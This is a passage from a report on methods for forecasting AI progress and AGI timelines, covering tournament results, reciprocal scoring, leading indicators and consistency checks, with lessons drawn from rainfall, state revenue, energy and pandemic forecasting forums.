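| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better on all four questions. If the questions had been independent, the likelihood ratio would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1, but all four depended on how quickly language models improved.

The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts' overestimate was larger. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, but were more accurate only on AI. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were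 nearly equally accurate.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change method but not the trend line. Many of the questions suited simple methods because they asked about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Still, a forum should publish a trend line beside its members' forecasts and score both. If the members can't beat the trend line over a few years, a minister could stop paying them for forecasts.

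The institute also checked whether forecasters' short-range accuracy correlated with their views of the long-range risks. The correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Luck strongly affects one person's score on 38 questions, which could hide a modest relationship. The risk of extinction also depends on much besides the speed of AI progress. More questions resolve in 2030, including one on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

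A survey run by the AI Digest allows a more direct comparison, between people with early and late dates for very capable AI. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast what would happen by the end of that year. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so they were a good deal more bullish than most experts. Epoch AI reviewed the results with the organisers and the AI Futures Project:

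| Question | Starting value in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
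| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly good, but forecasters who answered late had an advantage because a new OpenAI model raised the best FrontierMath score to 24% and the best SWE-bench score to 71.7% while the survey was open. The forecasters did worse on effects outside the laboratory, predicting about half the revenue that the companies earned and three times as much public concern as there was.

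People who expected such machines by 2030 scored slightly worse than people who expected them later, but the difference was not statistically significant. Those with early dates tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but the two beliefs don't have to go together. Epoch AI mentions Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. He differs from Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project largely over how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards AGI. Two people who disagree in this way could make identical forecasts for next year's scores, and a forum would learn nothing about their dispute by grading those forecasts, however many it collected.

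Panels less enthusiastic about AI have tended to underestimate benchmark progress. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of benchmark scores, and within a year AI had far exceeded the forecast for mathematics. In late 2025 LEAP's experts also underestimated progress on hard programming problems. In spring 2026, LEAP's median forecasts for the longest 80% time horizon at the end of the year were around 3 to 3.5 hours, and METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May. AI had therefore made most or all of the progress expected for the year with almost eight months left.

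Moving every new forecast up to correct for this could make some forecasts worse. The AI Digest's forecasters predicted too high a score on SWE-bench, and a correction that suits benchmark scores may be wrong for jobs or public opinion. The chair could instead print each group's past errors on similar questions next to its new forecasts, so that readers can make their own adjustments.

### Does short-range skill last?

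Very few precise 25-year forecasts have been checked. Open Philanthropy notes that past long-range forecasts are often too vague to score, and that the data needed to score even precise ones may no longer be reliable or available.

One exception is a set of forecasts that Philip Tetlock collected from specialists and generalists in 1988 and 1997. He asked how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last forecasts could not be scored until 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) found that specialists were more accurate than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

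*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a follow-up by the same team, measures how well the forecasters told apart events that happened and events that didn't. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that didn't, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

| Topic and group | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
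| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders, both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The nuclear specialists lost almost no accuracy over 25 years. On average, they gave North Korea a 72% chance of getting nuclear weapons within that time and Taiwan a 1% chance, while the generalists gave them 52% and 7%. If a government had acted whenever the specialists' five-year forecast reached 30%, it would have acted on 82% of the new nuclear powers and, needlessly, on 4% of the other countries.

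Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that the samples were small, the forecasters were rushed, and anyone with a relevant postgraduate education who saw the topic as central to their work counted as an expert. They also note that the nuclear result depends on only three countries that got the bomb (India, Pakistan and North Korea). The specialists gave Iran a 52% chance of getting it too, and the team thinks the specialists' advantage would have vanished if Iran had succeeded and led others in the region to do the same.

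The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested to the team that the two topics differed because a country needs certain technology, money and motives to build a bomb, which a specialist can check one by one, while borders change for all sorts of local reasons. Poast's *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* (2023), another reply to the study, gives as one possible explanation that nuclear proliferation is a technical subject.

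Some AI questions resemble the nuclear ones. A specialist can forecast how much computing power a company could have in 2030 by examining chip factories, power stations and budgets. AGI has no agreed list of requirements, so it may be more like the border questions, where 25-year forecasts were still well above chance but specialists had no clear advantage. Tetlock's team also chose slow-changing topics, where fewer than a quarter of cases changed over 25 years. The best scores on some AI benchmarks have gone from near zero to near perfect in a little over a year, so the study may make forecasting AI look easier than it is.

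*How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (Kott and Perconti, 2025) is more encouraging, putting the accuracy of long-term forecasts at 76% or better, depending on what counts as accurate. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how surprising the forecasts were, because an unsurprising forecast, such as that armies will still use tanks in 20 years, is likely to be right.

In Tetlock's study, accuracy fell faster on the topic where specialists had no advantage even over short periods. This comparison covers only two topics, so the pattern could be a coincidence. But a forum can easily check, for each topic, whether its specialists beat its generalists on next year's questions. It should be most cautious about long-range forecasts on topics where the specialists don't do better.

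### Leading indicators

Leading indicators are things people can observe soon that bear on a forecast that resolves much later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests two that should make people revise a belief in long timelines: AI finishing several-week software projects by itself, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

Suppose Ella and Finn are considering two possible worlds. In the fast world AGI arrives by 2035, and in the slow world it doesn't. Ella gives the fast world a 70% chance and Finn gives it 10%. They agree that a certain indicator has an 80% chance of appearing next year in the fast world and a 30% chance in the slow one. If someone starts with probability *p* for the fast world and the indicator appears, the new probability is

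$$P(\text{fast}\mid\text{indicator}) = \frac{0.8p}{0.8p + 0.3(1-p)}$$

For Ella this is 0.56/0.65, or 86%. For Finn it is 0.08/0.35, or 23%. Both have moved towards the fast world, but the gap between them has grown slightly. If more indicators of the same strength appear, and each is independent of the others once we know which world it is, their forecasts change as follows:

| Indicators that have appeared | Ella | Finn | Gap |
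|---|---|---|---|
| None yet due | 70% | 10% | 60 points |
| One | 86% | 23% | 63 points |
| Two | 94% | 44% | 50 points |
| Three | 98% | 68% | 30 points |

Each indicator multiplies both people's odds by 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, so Ella's odds stay 21 times as high as Finn's. The gap in percentage points closes only because Ella's forecast has little room left to rise. A chair who judged the first indicator by whether it brought the two forecasts closer together would call it a failure, even though both people learned from it and Finn more than doubled his forecast.

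A missing indicator is also informative. If the first one doesn't appear when due, Ella's forecast falls to 40% and Finn's to 3%, and the gap between them shrinks to 37 points.

All this assumes they agree on the 80% and the 30%. If Finn thought the indicator had an 80% chance of appearing in either world, he would not change his forecast when it appeared. Many sceptics see benchmark scores this way. The organisers should therefore ask each member for both probabilities before anyone knows whether the indicator will appear. Otherwise Finn could accept the indicator in January and then dismiss it if it appeared by December.

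A forum can find useful indicators by using conditional trees, in which experts name events that would change their minds and then events that would make those events more likely. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then described events that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change that estimate. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with clear rules for resolving them. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their extinction forecast would change if it did or did not happen.

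The researchers ranked the questions by how much information each person expected to get from the answer. Their measure allows for the chance of each answer as well as the size of the change. A simpler one, the average number of points by which a forecast will move, works in a similar way:

$$V = P(E)\,\bigl|P(F\mid E)-P(F)\bigr| + \bigl(1-P(E)\bigr)\,\bigl|P(F\mid \text{not }E)-P(F)\bigr|$$

Here *F* is the fast world and *E* is the indicator. The indicator in the example would move Ella's probability of the fast world by 21 points on average. A much more dramatic sign might have a 5% chance of appearing in the fast world and a 0.1% chance in the slow one. If it appeared, her probability would rise to 99%, but she thinks it almost certainly won't, so on average it would move her probability by only about 2 points. Forums can easily waste time on signs like that because they are the most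 exciting to discuss.

An indicator can also be more informative to one person than to another. The one that shifts Ella's forecast by 21 points on average shifts Finn's by 9. In the interviews and ratings, experts tended to favour questions about advanced capabilities and whether AI does what people want, while superforecasters favoured questions about concrete harms. If a chair picks questions using only one camp's ratings, the other camp will probably find them uninteresting.

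McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average. The comparison slightly favors their method, because people on those websites choose questions they find interesting and were not looking for clues about extinction.

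Even the best questions provided only a small part of the available information. The top question, whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and meet an ineffectual response, provided 6.3% of the maximum possible for any question. One of the best questions for 2030 was whether AI systems would restrict large numbers of people, for instance by keeping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from voting. It provided 3.6%. The best popular question provided 0.3%.

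These ratings come from just eight people, who were predicting how much they would change their minds. Nobody can check those predictions until the questions resolve. The work also took more than 20 long interviews. The researchers suggest asking each expert for fewer indicators and writing only one or two questions per interview, which would suit a forum that meets every few months.

### Predicting other forecasters

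*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested an earlier version of the method that the persuasion tournament used for dates after 2030. Two teams of forecasters with good track records work separately on the same question, and the organisers pay each forecaster more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median.

The idea is that a skilled forecaster expects the other team to be skilled and conscientious too. If she can't predict their mistakes, her best guess about their answer is her own best guess about the truth. So she has a reason to work hard on a question about 2100, even though she won't live to see it resolve.

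But the same payments would reward everyone for giving the same lazy answer. If all the forecasters say that pandemics will kill nobody in the next century, they all win, and anyone who does the research and forecasts 500 million deaths loses. The researchers argue that this won't happen if the forecasters know that at least one person will do the work honestly and that careful work leads to one answer. They also recommend large teams, so that a useful fact is unlikely to be known by only one person, and secrecy about who is on which team, so that friends can't coordinate.

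Their experiment in June 2021 had 1,284 online participants after exclusions. They forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. The researchers randomly offered some of them prizes for accuracy and others prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, while the rest could win prizes only by lottery. This table gives their median errors compared with the lottery group's average, in standard deviations, where lower is better:

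| Prizes for | Error in the central forecast | Error in the full range |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Luck | −0.34 | −0.32 |

For central forecasts, rewarding people for matching superforecasters worked as well as rewarding accuracy. It worked slightly less well for forecasts of the full range of outcomes. Both methods worked better than the lottery. This is good evidence that rewarding matches makes people try harder, but weaker evidence that it would work for questions about AGI, because the questions tested resolved within four weeks and superforecasters were likely to be good at them.

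The researchers also used the method on questions that can't resolve. In the summer of 2020, they asked two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, and how many would die under each of 13 policies, such as a national mask mandate. The teams did not communicate, but their rankings of the policies were very similar (a correlation of 0.83). Later studies supported some of the rankings, such as the small effect of banning only gatherings of more than 50 people, but found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the teams had ranked as the best single policy.

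The two groups' combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020, and the official count was just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000, but the count had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September. The 2020 count was within the range they thought plausible, near their 75th percentile. Still, no one could have told from the teams' agreement on policies that they were underestimating the pandemic.

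The mathematics of the method explains how it can reward a shared error. Suppose a forecaster cares about being right with weight *α* and about the prize with weight *π*, and both penalties grow with the square of the distance. Her best answer is

$$f = \frac{\alpha\,T + \pi\,M}{\alpha+\pi}$$

where *T* is her estimate of the truth and *M* is the median she expects from the other team. If she expects everyone to make the same estimate, *M* equals *T* and she reports what she believes. But suppose she thinks AI has a 60% chance of reaching some milestone by 2030 and expects the other team to say 20%. If she cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth, she should report 30%. Had the organisers used no prize, she would have said 60%.

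The Mathematical Olympiad question shows how this could lead a forum to reward the wrong forecasters. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to the result that occurred. If the organisers had scored people on how closely they matched that figure, someone who also said 2.3% would have got a perfect score, and someone who said 50% would have scored far worse. The Brier score, which compares forecasts with the actual result, reverses that ranking. Lower scores are better, and the person who said 50% gets 0.25, while the one who said 2.3% gets 0.95.

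In the COVID-19 study, seven of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief. A forum should therefore collect each member's forecast separately, as the tournament did. It could also ask each camp to predict the other's forecasts, to check whether people understand their opponents.

In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also propose using the method to test how well people judge which questions are informative and which explanations are insightful. This seems a safer use for a forum, because a panel that picks an uninformative indicator wastes a few hours, whereas a shared error about AGI could mislead a government for years.

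### Checks that need no outcome

A chair can check whether a member's probabilities are consistent as soon as the member gives them. For example, the probability of AGI by 2040 can't be lower than the probability by 2030. Such mistakes are common enough that Karger and colleagues excluded 72 people from their experiment for giving impossible ranges on at least two questions. In the AI Digest survey, some people forecast an average score on RE-Bench above the theoretical maximum, which Epoch AI puts at about 1.82.

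Risks that build up over time are harder to keep consistent. If an event has the same chance *f* each year, and the years are independent, its chance over *T* years is

$$P = 1-(1-f)^T$$

A 1% chance each year compounds to 63% over a century, but Tetlock and colleagues describe people who would add the yearly figures and say 100%, or average them and say 1%. The same arithmetic helps show what a forecaster must believe about the future. LEAP's median expert gives AGI a chance of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. If the yearly chance were constant, a 20% chance by 2039 would mean only about 34% by 2050 and 49% by 2065, so the expert's figures imply that the yearly chance will rise. A chair could ask the panelists why, since someone who thinks progress depends on rapid growth in computing power might expect the yearly chance to fall once that growth slows.

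Consistent probabilities can still be badly wrong, and two mistakes can cancel out. Someone who overestimates the risk over five years may still give a sensible figure for 25 years if she increases it too little for the longer period. The chair should ask members to explain inconsistencies and let them decide which number to change.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls for teams to challenge the main assumptions of influential forecasting models, show how the results change with the inputs, and compare predictions with outcomes as they arrive. It recommends that these teams be independent of the companies whose futures they predict.

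One member of a forum could share the code and data behind a forecast, and another could try to reproduce its date. If the second member gets a different date, one of them has made a mistake or left out a step. If she gets the same date, she can change one assumption at a time to see which ones the date depends on. She can also run the model on data that stops at the end of 2023 and compare its predictions for 2025 with what happened. This test is less convincing than a real forecast, because the model's builders already knew what happened in 2025 and may have adjusted the model to fit. If a complicated model still predicts 2025 no better than a trend line does, it probably doesn't deserve much weight.

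Finally, the forum can examine how members change their forecasts. A consistent forecaster can't expect her probability to rise or fall on average, so over many questions Ella's increases should not usually lead to more increases. If they do, she is reacting too slowly to news. She can also react too much. For a consistent forecaster who starts at probability *p₀*, the squared changes satisfy, on average,

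$$E\Bigl[\sum_t (p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\Bigr] \le p_0(1-p_0)$$

If a forecast starts at 50%, the squares of its changes should add up to no more than 0.25 on average, however long the question stays open. If Ella swings between 30% and 70% ten times, her total is 1.6. A total that high could be bad luck on one question, but if it happens on question after question, she is overreacting to noise.

To learn why a forecast changed, organisers need to get the reason in writing at the time. Epoch AI tried afterwards to find out why the AI Digest's forecasters had missed on revenue, such as whether they had confused annualised revenue with the year's total. Only 33 people had explained their forecasts, and 22 of those explanations were too vague to tell. The written reasons for the Cybench forecasts were more useful. Some people had not extended the existing trend, and many had expected companies to avoid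 publishing high scores that might alarm the public. A forum can correct both mistakes in its next round.

When members change a forecast, they should record the old and new probabilities, what they learned in between, and what would make them change back. They should also note when a forecast changed only because they reinterpreted the question, since that change doesn't reflect new evidence about AI.

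Written reasons matter even when forecasts are right. LEAP's median expert expects the leading AI companies to be worth $20 million per employee by the end of 2030, up from $14.2 million in late 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some panelists attribute high valuations to a bubble, while others think AI agents will let companies earn far more without hiring. If the figure reaches $20 million, both groups will score equally well. The organisers could then check whether revenue had grown as fast as share prices, and ask the group whose reason was wrong what it now expects for 2040.

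## What have similar forums achieved in other fields?

Some forums in other fields make forecasts whose outcomes are known within months, so researchers have been able to check how well the forums work. African weather services agree on a rainfall outlook before each rainy season, and officials in about half of American states agree on a forecast of state tax revenue. Stanford University's Energy Modeling Forum has compared long-range energy models since 1976. During the COVID-19 pandemic, British and American groups combined projections from many teams of epidemiologists. Several of these forums got people to use the same forecasts. The best evidence that a forum improved the forecasts comes from the pandemic groups, which combined them by formula instead of negotiating them.

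### Rainfall outlooks in Africa

Forecasters held the first Regional Climate Outlook Forum in southern Africa in September 1997 (Graham, Colman and colleagues, 2012, *Use of dynamical seasonal forecasts in the consensus outlooks of African Regional*). The forecasters wanted to agree on the prospects for the coming season and share them with the public. The World Meteorological Organization now supports such forums in many parts of the world. The Greater Horn of Africa forum has issued forecasts since 1998 and meets three times a year.

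*Skill of dynamical and GHACOF consensus seasonal forecasts of East African rainfall* (Walker, Birch and colleagues, 2019) describes how the forum worked at the time of the study. Forecasters from each country attended a workshop, where they combined several global climate models and statistical forecasts with their knowledge of their own climate. Each national team divided its country into zones and gave each zone probabilities of above-normal, near-normal and below-normal rainfall. Each category covers a third of past years, so a forecaster with no information about the season would assign 33% to each. The regional centre in Nairobi then joined the national maps into one. If two countries' forecasts disagreed at their border, their teams had to justify them and settle the difference. The forecasters then presented the map at a public meeting, where people working in agriculture, energy,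 water and health could question them.

Walker and colleagues compared 18 years of these forecasts (1998–2015) with what the UK Met Office's seasonal model produced when run on the same years. They divided the region into a grid and took the category with the highest probability as the forecast for each square. Many users read the outlook this way, although forecasters advise against it. They graded the results with the Heidke skill score:

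$$\text{HSS} = \frac{PC - E}{1 - E}$$

Here *PC* is the share of forecasts that were correct and *E* is the share that would be correct by chance. A perfect forecaster scores 1 and a guesser scores 0. For the short rains (October to December), 40.8% of the forum's forecasts were correct, compared with 33.3% expected by chance, so its score was 0.075/0.667, or 0.11.

The last two columns of this table follow from the counts that Walker and colleagues published:

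| Season and forecaster | Share of forecasts for "near normal" | Heidke score | Forecasts of wet or dry that were right | Forecasts of wet or dry with the opposite outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short rains, forum | 71% | 0.11 | 58% | 11% |
| Short rains, Met Office model | 38% | 0.17 | 48% | 22% |
| Long rains (March to May), forum | 81% | 0.02 | 36% | 33% |
| Long rains, Met Office model | 29% | 0.04 | 36% | 32% |

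The forum chose "near normal" most of the time, and in both seasons those forecasts were right only 34% of the time. Forecasters favored this category partly because they often started by giving it a 40% probability, so wet or dry had to reach 40% to become the headline forecast. They also avoided giving wet and dry equal probabilities, because users considered such a forecast useless.

This hedging can lead users to make much worse decisions. Suppose the evidence supports a 45% chance of a wet season, 33% of a normal one and 22% of a dry one, but the forecasters publish 35%, 40% and 25%. A farmer who prepares for the most likely category will prepare for a normal season and be right 33% of the time instead of 45%.

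The forecasters seem to have known more than they published. In the short rains, when they moved the probability of a wet or dry season away from a third, the actual frequency differed from a third by even more, in the same direction. The Met Office model's shifts were too large. When the forum forecast a wet or dry season in the short rains, it was right more often than the model and half as likely to see the opposite season occur. But it made such forecasts less than half as often as the model, perhaps only in the easiest years. It correctly forecast 31% of the wet cases and 19% of the dry ones, compared with the model's 48% and 42%.

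Walker and colleagues did not test whether the differences in skill were statistically significant, because the two sets of forecasts were not fully comparable. For example, the forum met in late August, so for the short rains it had to use older model runs than those in the main comparison. The model still did better when they limited it to the older runs. The table also contains less evidence than it seems to, because the 900 or so forecasts in each row come from only 18 seasons, and neighbouring squares tend to get similar weather.

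Accuracy seems to have depended more on how predictable the season was than on who made the forecast. The correlation between the model's forecasts and actual rainfall was 0.69 in the short rains and 0.07 in the long rains. The short rains depend heavily on the Indian Ocean Dipole, the temperature difference between the ocean's western and eastern parts. Both the forum and the model did much better in years when the model forecast a strong dipole. When the Indian and Pacific Oceans were both near their usual temperatures, the forum's forecasts were about as good as guessing. A simple statistical model using August sea temperatures did at least as well as the Met Office's, with a correlation of 0.77, though such models often do worse on years that weren't used to build them.

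An earlier review for the World Meteorological Organization, cited by Walker and colleagues, found that the forums in eastern, western and southern Africa all gave the near-normal category too much probability. *Quality and Value of Seasonal Precipitation Forecasts Issued by the West African* (2019) reports that the West African experts also relied on judgement to reinterpret the output of statistical models.

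In May 2019, the East African forum switched to an objective method that relies mainly on climate models. African SWIFT's *Improved seasonal forecast for Eastern Africa potential to improve community resilience* (2019) explains that nobody could exactly reproduce the old forecasts, because they depended on the judgement of whoever was in the room. Users also couldn't feed them into other models, such as crop or river models. The table therefore describes the old procedure, and the new one may do better. In West Africa, forecasters still discuss the evidence and agree on an outlook. However, ACMAD, a pan-African weather centre, reports that they check how well each model has performed and write a brief for policymakers.

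The meetings have benefits that skill scores don't measure. They train forecasters from countries with small weather services and let users ask questions. In 2009, the Kenya Red Cross acted on a forecast by giving farmers extra seed, and a bumper harvest followed. Collections of success stories like this one rarely include farmers who prepared for rain that never came, so they can't show whether users gained overall.

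### One revenue figure in the American states

A rainfall forum can publish three probabilities, but a state legislature needs one figure for how much it can spend. A governor who wants spending cuts may prefer a low forecast, and a legislator who wants to fund a new programme may prefer a high one. In a consensus process, forecasters from both branches of government have to agree on the figure before budget negotiations begin. *Improving State Revenue Forecasting*, from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, counted 28 states that did this, up from 23 in 1997.

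Florida has one of the most formal versions. The Florida Office of Economic and Demographic Research describes a system that began informally in 1970 and became law in 1985. Each forecast needs the consent of all four "principals", who are professional staff from the governor's office, the state senate, the state house of representatives and the research office itself. They meet in public, in three main rounds a year, and can ask other people for alternative forecasts.

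Members of Florida's revenue estimating conference start with a national economic forecast, use it to build one for Florida, and then estimate revenue from each tax. Under the Florida Senate's *Consensus estimating conferences; general provisions* (2020), they must assume that current law will not change unless they all agree otherwise or another law requires it. They model proposed laws separately, as changes from the current-law baseline. Similar conferences forecast school enrolment, health-care costs and other demands on the budget, and most rely heavily on the same economic and population forecasts. State agencies and courts must use the results, and the legislature has used them consistently since 1970 although it doesn't have to.

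The forecasters soon learn how accurate their forecasts were. In the first five months of the 2025–26 fiscal year, Florida collected $486.9 million more than they had estimated in August 2025, according to Florida TaxWatch (2026). In January they raised the estimate for the whole fiscal year by $502.5 million. The state had already collected nearly all of that, so they evidently did not expect revenue to keep exceeding the August estimate. January revenue was then 0.4% below the new forecast. News Service of Florida's *January Revenue Falls Short of Forecast* (2026) reports that the state's economists attributed the shortfall to noise.

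Agreeing on a figure does not seem to make it much more accurate. Boyd and Dadayan (2014), in *State Tax Revenue Forecasting Accuracy*, compared forecasts of the three main state taxes with actual collections. These are the median errors for 1987–2007, ignoring whether the forecast was too high or too low:

| How the state makes its forecast | Error in states that do this | Error in other states |
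|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| Executive branch | 3.4% | 3.5% |
| Experts | 3.7% | 3.3% |
| Separate forecast by the legislature | 3.7% | 3.4% |

In a state that collects $50 billion a year, a tenth of a percentage point is about $50 million, but the difference could easily be due to chance. When Boyd and Dadayan allowed for how hard each state's revenue was to predict, none of the arrangements was statistically significantly related to accuracy. States also differ in what they call a consensus. In North Carolina, for instance, neither branch has to use the agreed figure.

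Timing mattered more, since each week between preparing a forecast and the start of the budget year added about 0.05 percentage points to the error. A process that took two weeks longer to reach agreement could therefore lose the whole 0.1-point advantage. Updating the forecast more often did not make it more accurate, but it does give officials better information as the year goes on.

Boyd and Dadayan also review studies more favorable to consensus forecasting. A 2004 study by William Voorhees found that errors fell as more parties had to agree, but the effect was small. Yuhua Qiao found that 11 of 27 consensus states had errors below 5% in each of three years, but this is weak evidence without the equivalent figure for other states.

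A panel's size may affect whether diversity improves its forecasts. *Organizational Structure and the Optimal Design of Policymaking Panels* (Krause and Douglas, 2013) studied the forecasts of revenue panels in 25 states between 1987 and 2008. Boyd and Dadayan report that in panels of three or four, a mix of parties, institutions and kinds of appointee improved accuracy slightly. In larger panels, more diversity made the forecasts worse, which Krause and Douglas attribute to the difficulty of coordinating people with different expertise. Krause and Douglas (2014) recommended longer terms, so that members learn to trust each other, and deliberations that rely only on information from the panel's own independent staff.

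Combining separate forecasts reduces errors, according to evidence from many fields that Boyd and Dadayan call "overwhelming". Negotiating a consensus is different, because an average uses everyone's estimate, while a unanimity rule lets the most reluctant member hold out for a figure that the others think is wrong.

Revenue forecasters also hedge, though in a different direction from the African forums. States tend to underestimate revenue when it is hard to predict. Boyd and Dadayan found no such tendency in a simple mechanical forecast, so the caution probably comes from the forecasters. Governors rarely complain about unexpected revenue, but a shortfall forces them to cut spending halfway through the year.

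The case for consensus forecasting depends mainly on whether politicians accept the result. In *State Revenue Forecasts and Political Acceptance*, Mikesell and Ross (2014) argue that accuracy is irrelevant if the people writing the budget ignore the forecast. They found that Indiana's deliberately political process produced better forecasts than simple rules such as repeating last year's revenue. Simple rules would also have made large, obvious errors in recessions, giving politicians an excuse to ignore the forecasts, and nobody's reputation would have depended on defending a formula.

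Indiana adopted its system after the process for agreeing on forecasts broke down in the mid-1970s, when different parties controlled different parts of the government. The earlier forecasts had not been especially inaccurate, according to Mikesell (2018) in *Often Wrong, Never Uncertain*. He rates the accuracy of the state's forecasts as average or slightly better, but he has helped make them since the 1970s, so he is not a neutral judge of the system.

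Consensus revenue forecasting seems to do more to end disputes over the numbers than to reduce errors. For more than fifty years, Florida's legislature has used a forecast it could have ignored. That is good evidence that legislators accept the forecast, though nobody can know how often they would have fought over the numbers without it.

### Stanford's Energy Modeling Forum

The Energy Modeling Forum, which began work at Stanford in 1976, brought energy modellers together with people from companies and governments who used their results. The models often disagreed, and the modellers were trying to describe economies twenty or thirty years ahead, whereas revenue forecasters find out within a year whether they were right.

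Three of its leading members, Hillard Huntington, John Weyant and James Sweeney, described its methods in a 1982 article, "Modeling for insights, not numbers". For each study, a working group of modellers and users picked a policy question and designed a set of scenarios. Every team ran its model on the same scenarios, using common assumptions about things such as economic growth and oil prices. The group then tried to explain why the results still differed. As the article's title suggests, they cared more about the explanation than about any one projection, which no one could check for decades.

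The forum's first study asked how much an economy would suffer if it used less energy. Much of the disagreement came down to how easily businesses and households could replace energy with other things, such as insulation or more efficient machines. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. Suppose energy makes up 4% of an economy's costs and the supply of everything else stays the same. In a common type of economic model, output is

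$$Y = \left[0.96 + 0.04\,E^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

where *E* is energy use, and both *Y* and *E* start at 1. If energy use falls by half, the loss of output depends enormously on *σ*:

| Elasticity of substitution | Loss of output |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3% |
| 0.2 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 29% |

Two modellers could agree on everything except *σ* and still forecast losses of 3% and 29%. They could then look for evidence about *σ*, for example by studying how factories responded to the last rise in oil prices.

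AI forecasters have a very similar argument. Even if AI systems could do the work of millions of researchers, progress would still depend partly on the computing power available for experiments. Forecasters who think clever researchers can easily make up for scarce computing power will expect a much faster takeoff than those who think they can't. A forum could ask each of them for a value of *σ* and run every model with both high and low values.

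The forum's method did not prevent large mistakes that the modellers shared. In the early 1980s, forecasters, including those in the forum's study of the world oil market, widely expected oil prices to keep rising. Instead, prices collapsed in 1986. In 1994, Huntington traced most of the error until 1986 to assumptions about economic growth and about oil supply from countries outside OPEC. He found that after 1986, the models' treatment of how demand responds to prices became a serious problem too.

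Common assumptions make models easier to compare, but if an assumption is wrong, every model shares the error. Teams in a forum on AI should therefore run each scenario twice, once with the common inputs to show how the models differ, and once with their own inputs to show what each team expects.

It is hard to say how useful the forum's insights were. The first study's finding that substitution mattered was true, and useful to any minister who learned it. But nobody tracked which insights held up, so the forum's record can't show whether attendees made better decisions than people who didn't attend.

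### Pandemic modelling groups

During the COVID-19 pandemic, British officials relied on SPI-M-O for projections for the next few weeks and the following winter. SPI-M-O was a group of modellers from universities and public bodies that advised SAGE, the government's scientific committee. Several teams independently estimated the reproduction number *R*, the average number of people each infected person infected. An epidemic grows if *R* is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

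The group combined the teams' estimates with a random-effects model, a method that medical researchers use to combine clinical trials. It gives estimate *i* a weight of

$$w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^2 + \tau^2}$$

where *sᵢ* is the team's own stated error and *τ* measures how much the models disagree beyond those errors. Suppose one team estimates *R* at 1.10 with an error of 0.02, and another at 0.90 with an error of 0.10. If the group looked only at the stated errors, the confident team would get 96% of the weight and the combined estimate would be 1.09. If *τ* is 0.1, the confident team gets only 66%, and the combined estimate falls to 1.03, with a range of about 0.87 to 1.19. Officials would then know that the epidemic might be growing or shrinking. The formula stops a team from dominating the answer just because it is very sure of itself, which would be a useful safeguard in AI forecasting.

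The group also combined projections of hospital admissions and deaths a few weeks ahead. It told readers that these showed what would happen if current trends and policies continued, and were not forecasts. In a 2024 paper, Harrison Manley and colleagues evaluated a year of these projections, starting in November 2021. The combined projections were closer to the outcome than those of the individual models while the epidemic was clearly growing or declining. They were most uncertain around the peaks, when officials most wanted to know what would happen next.

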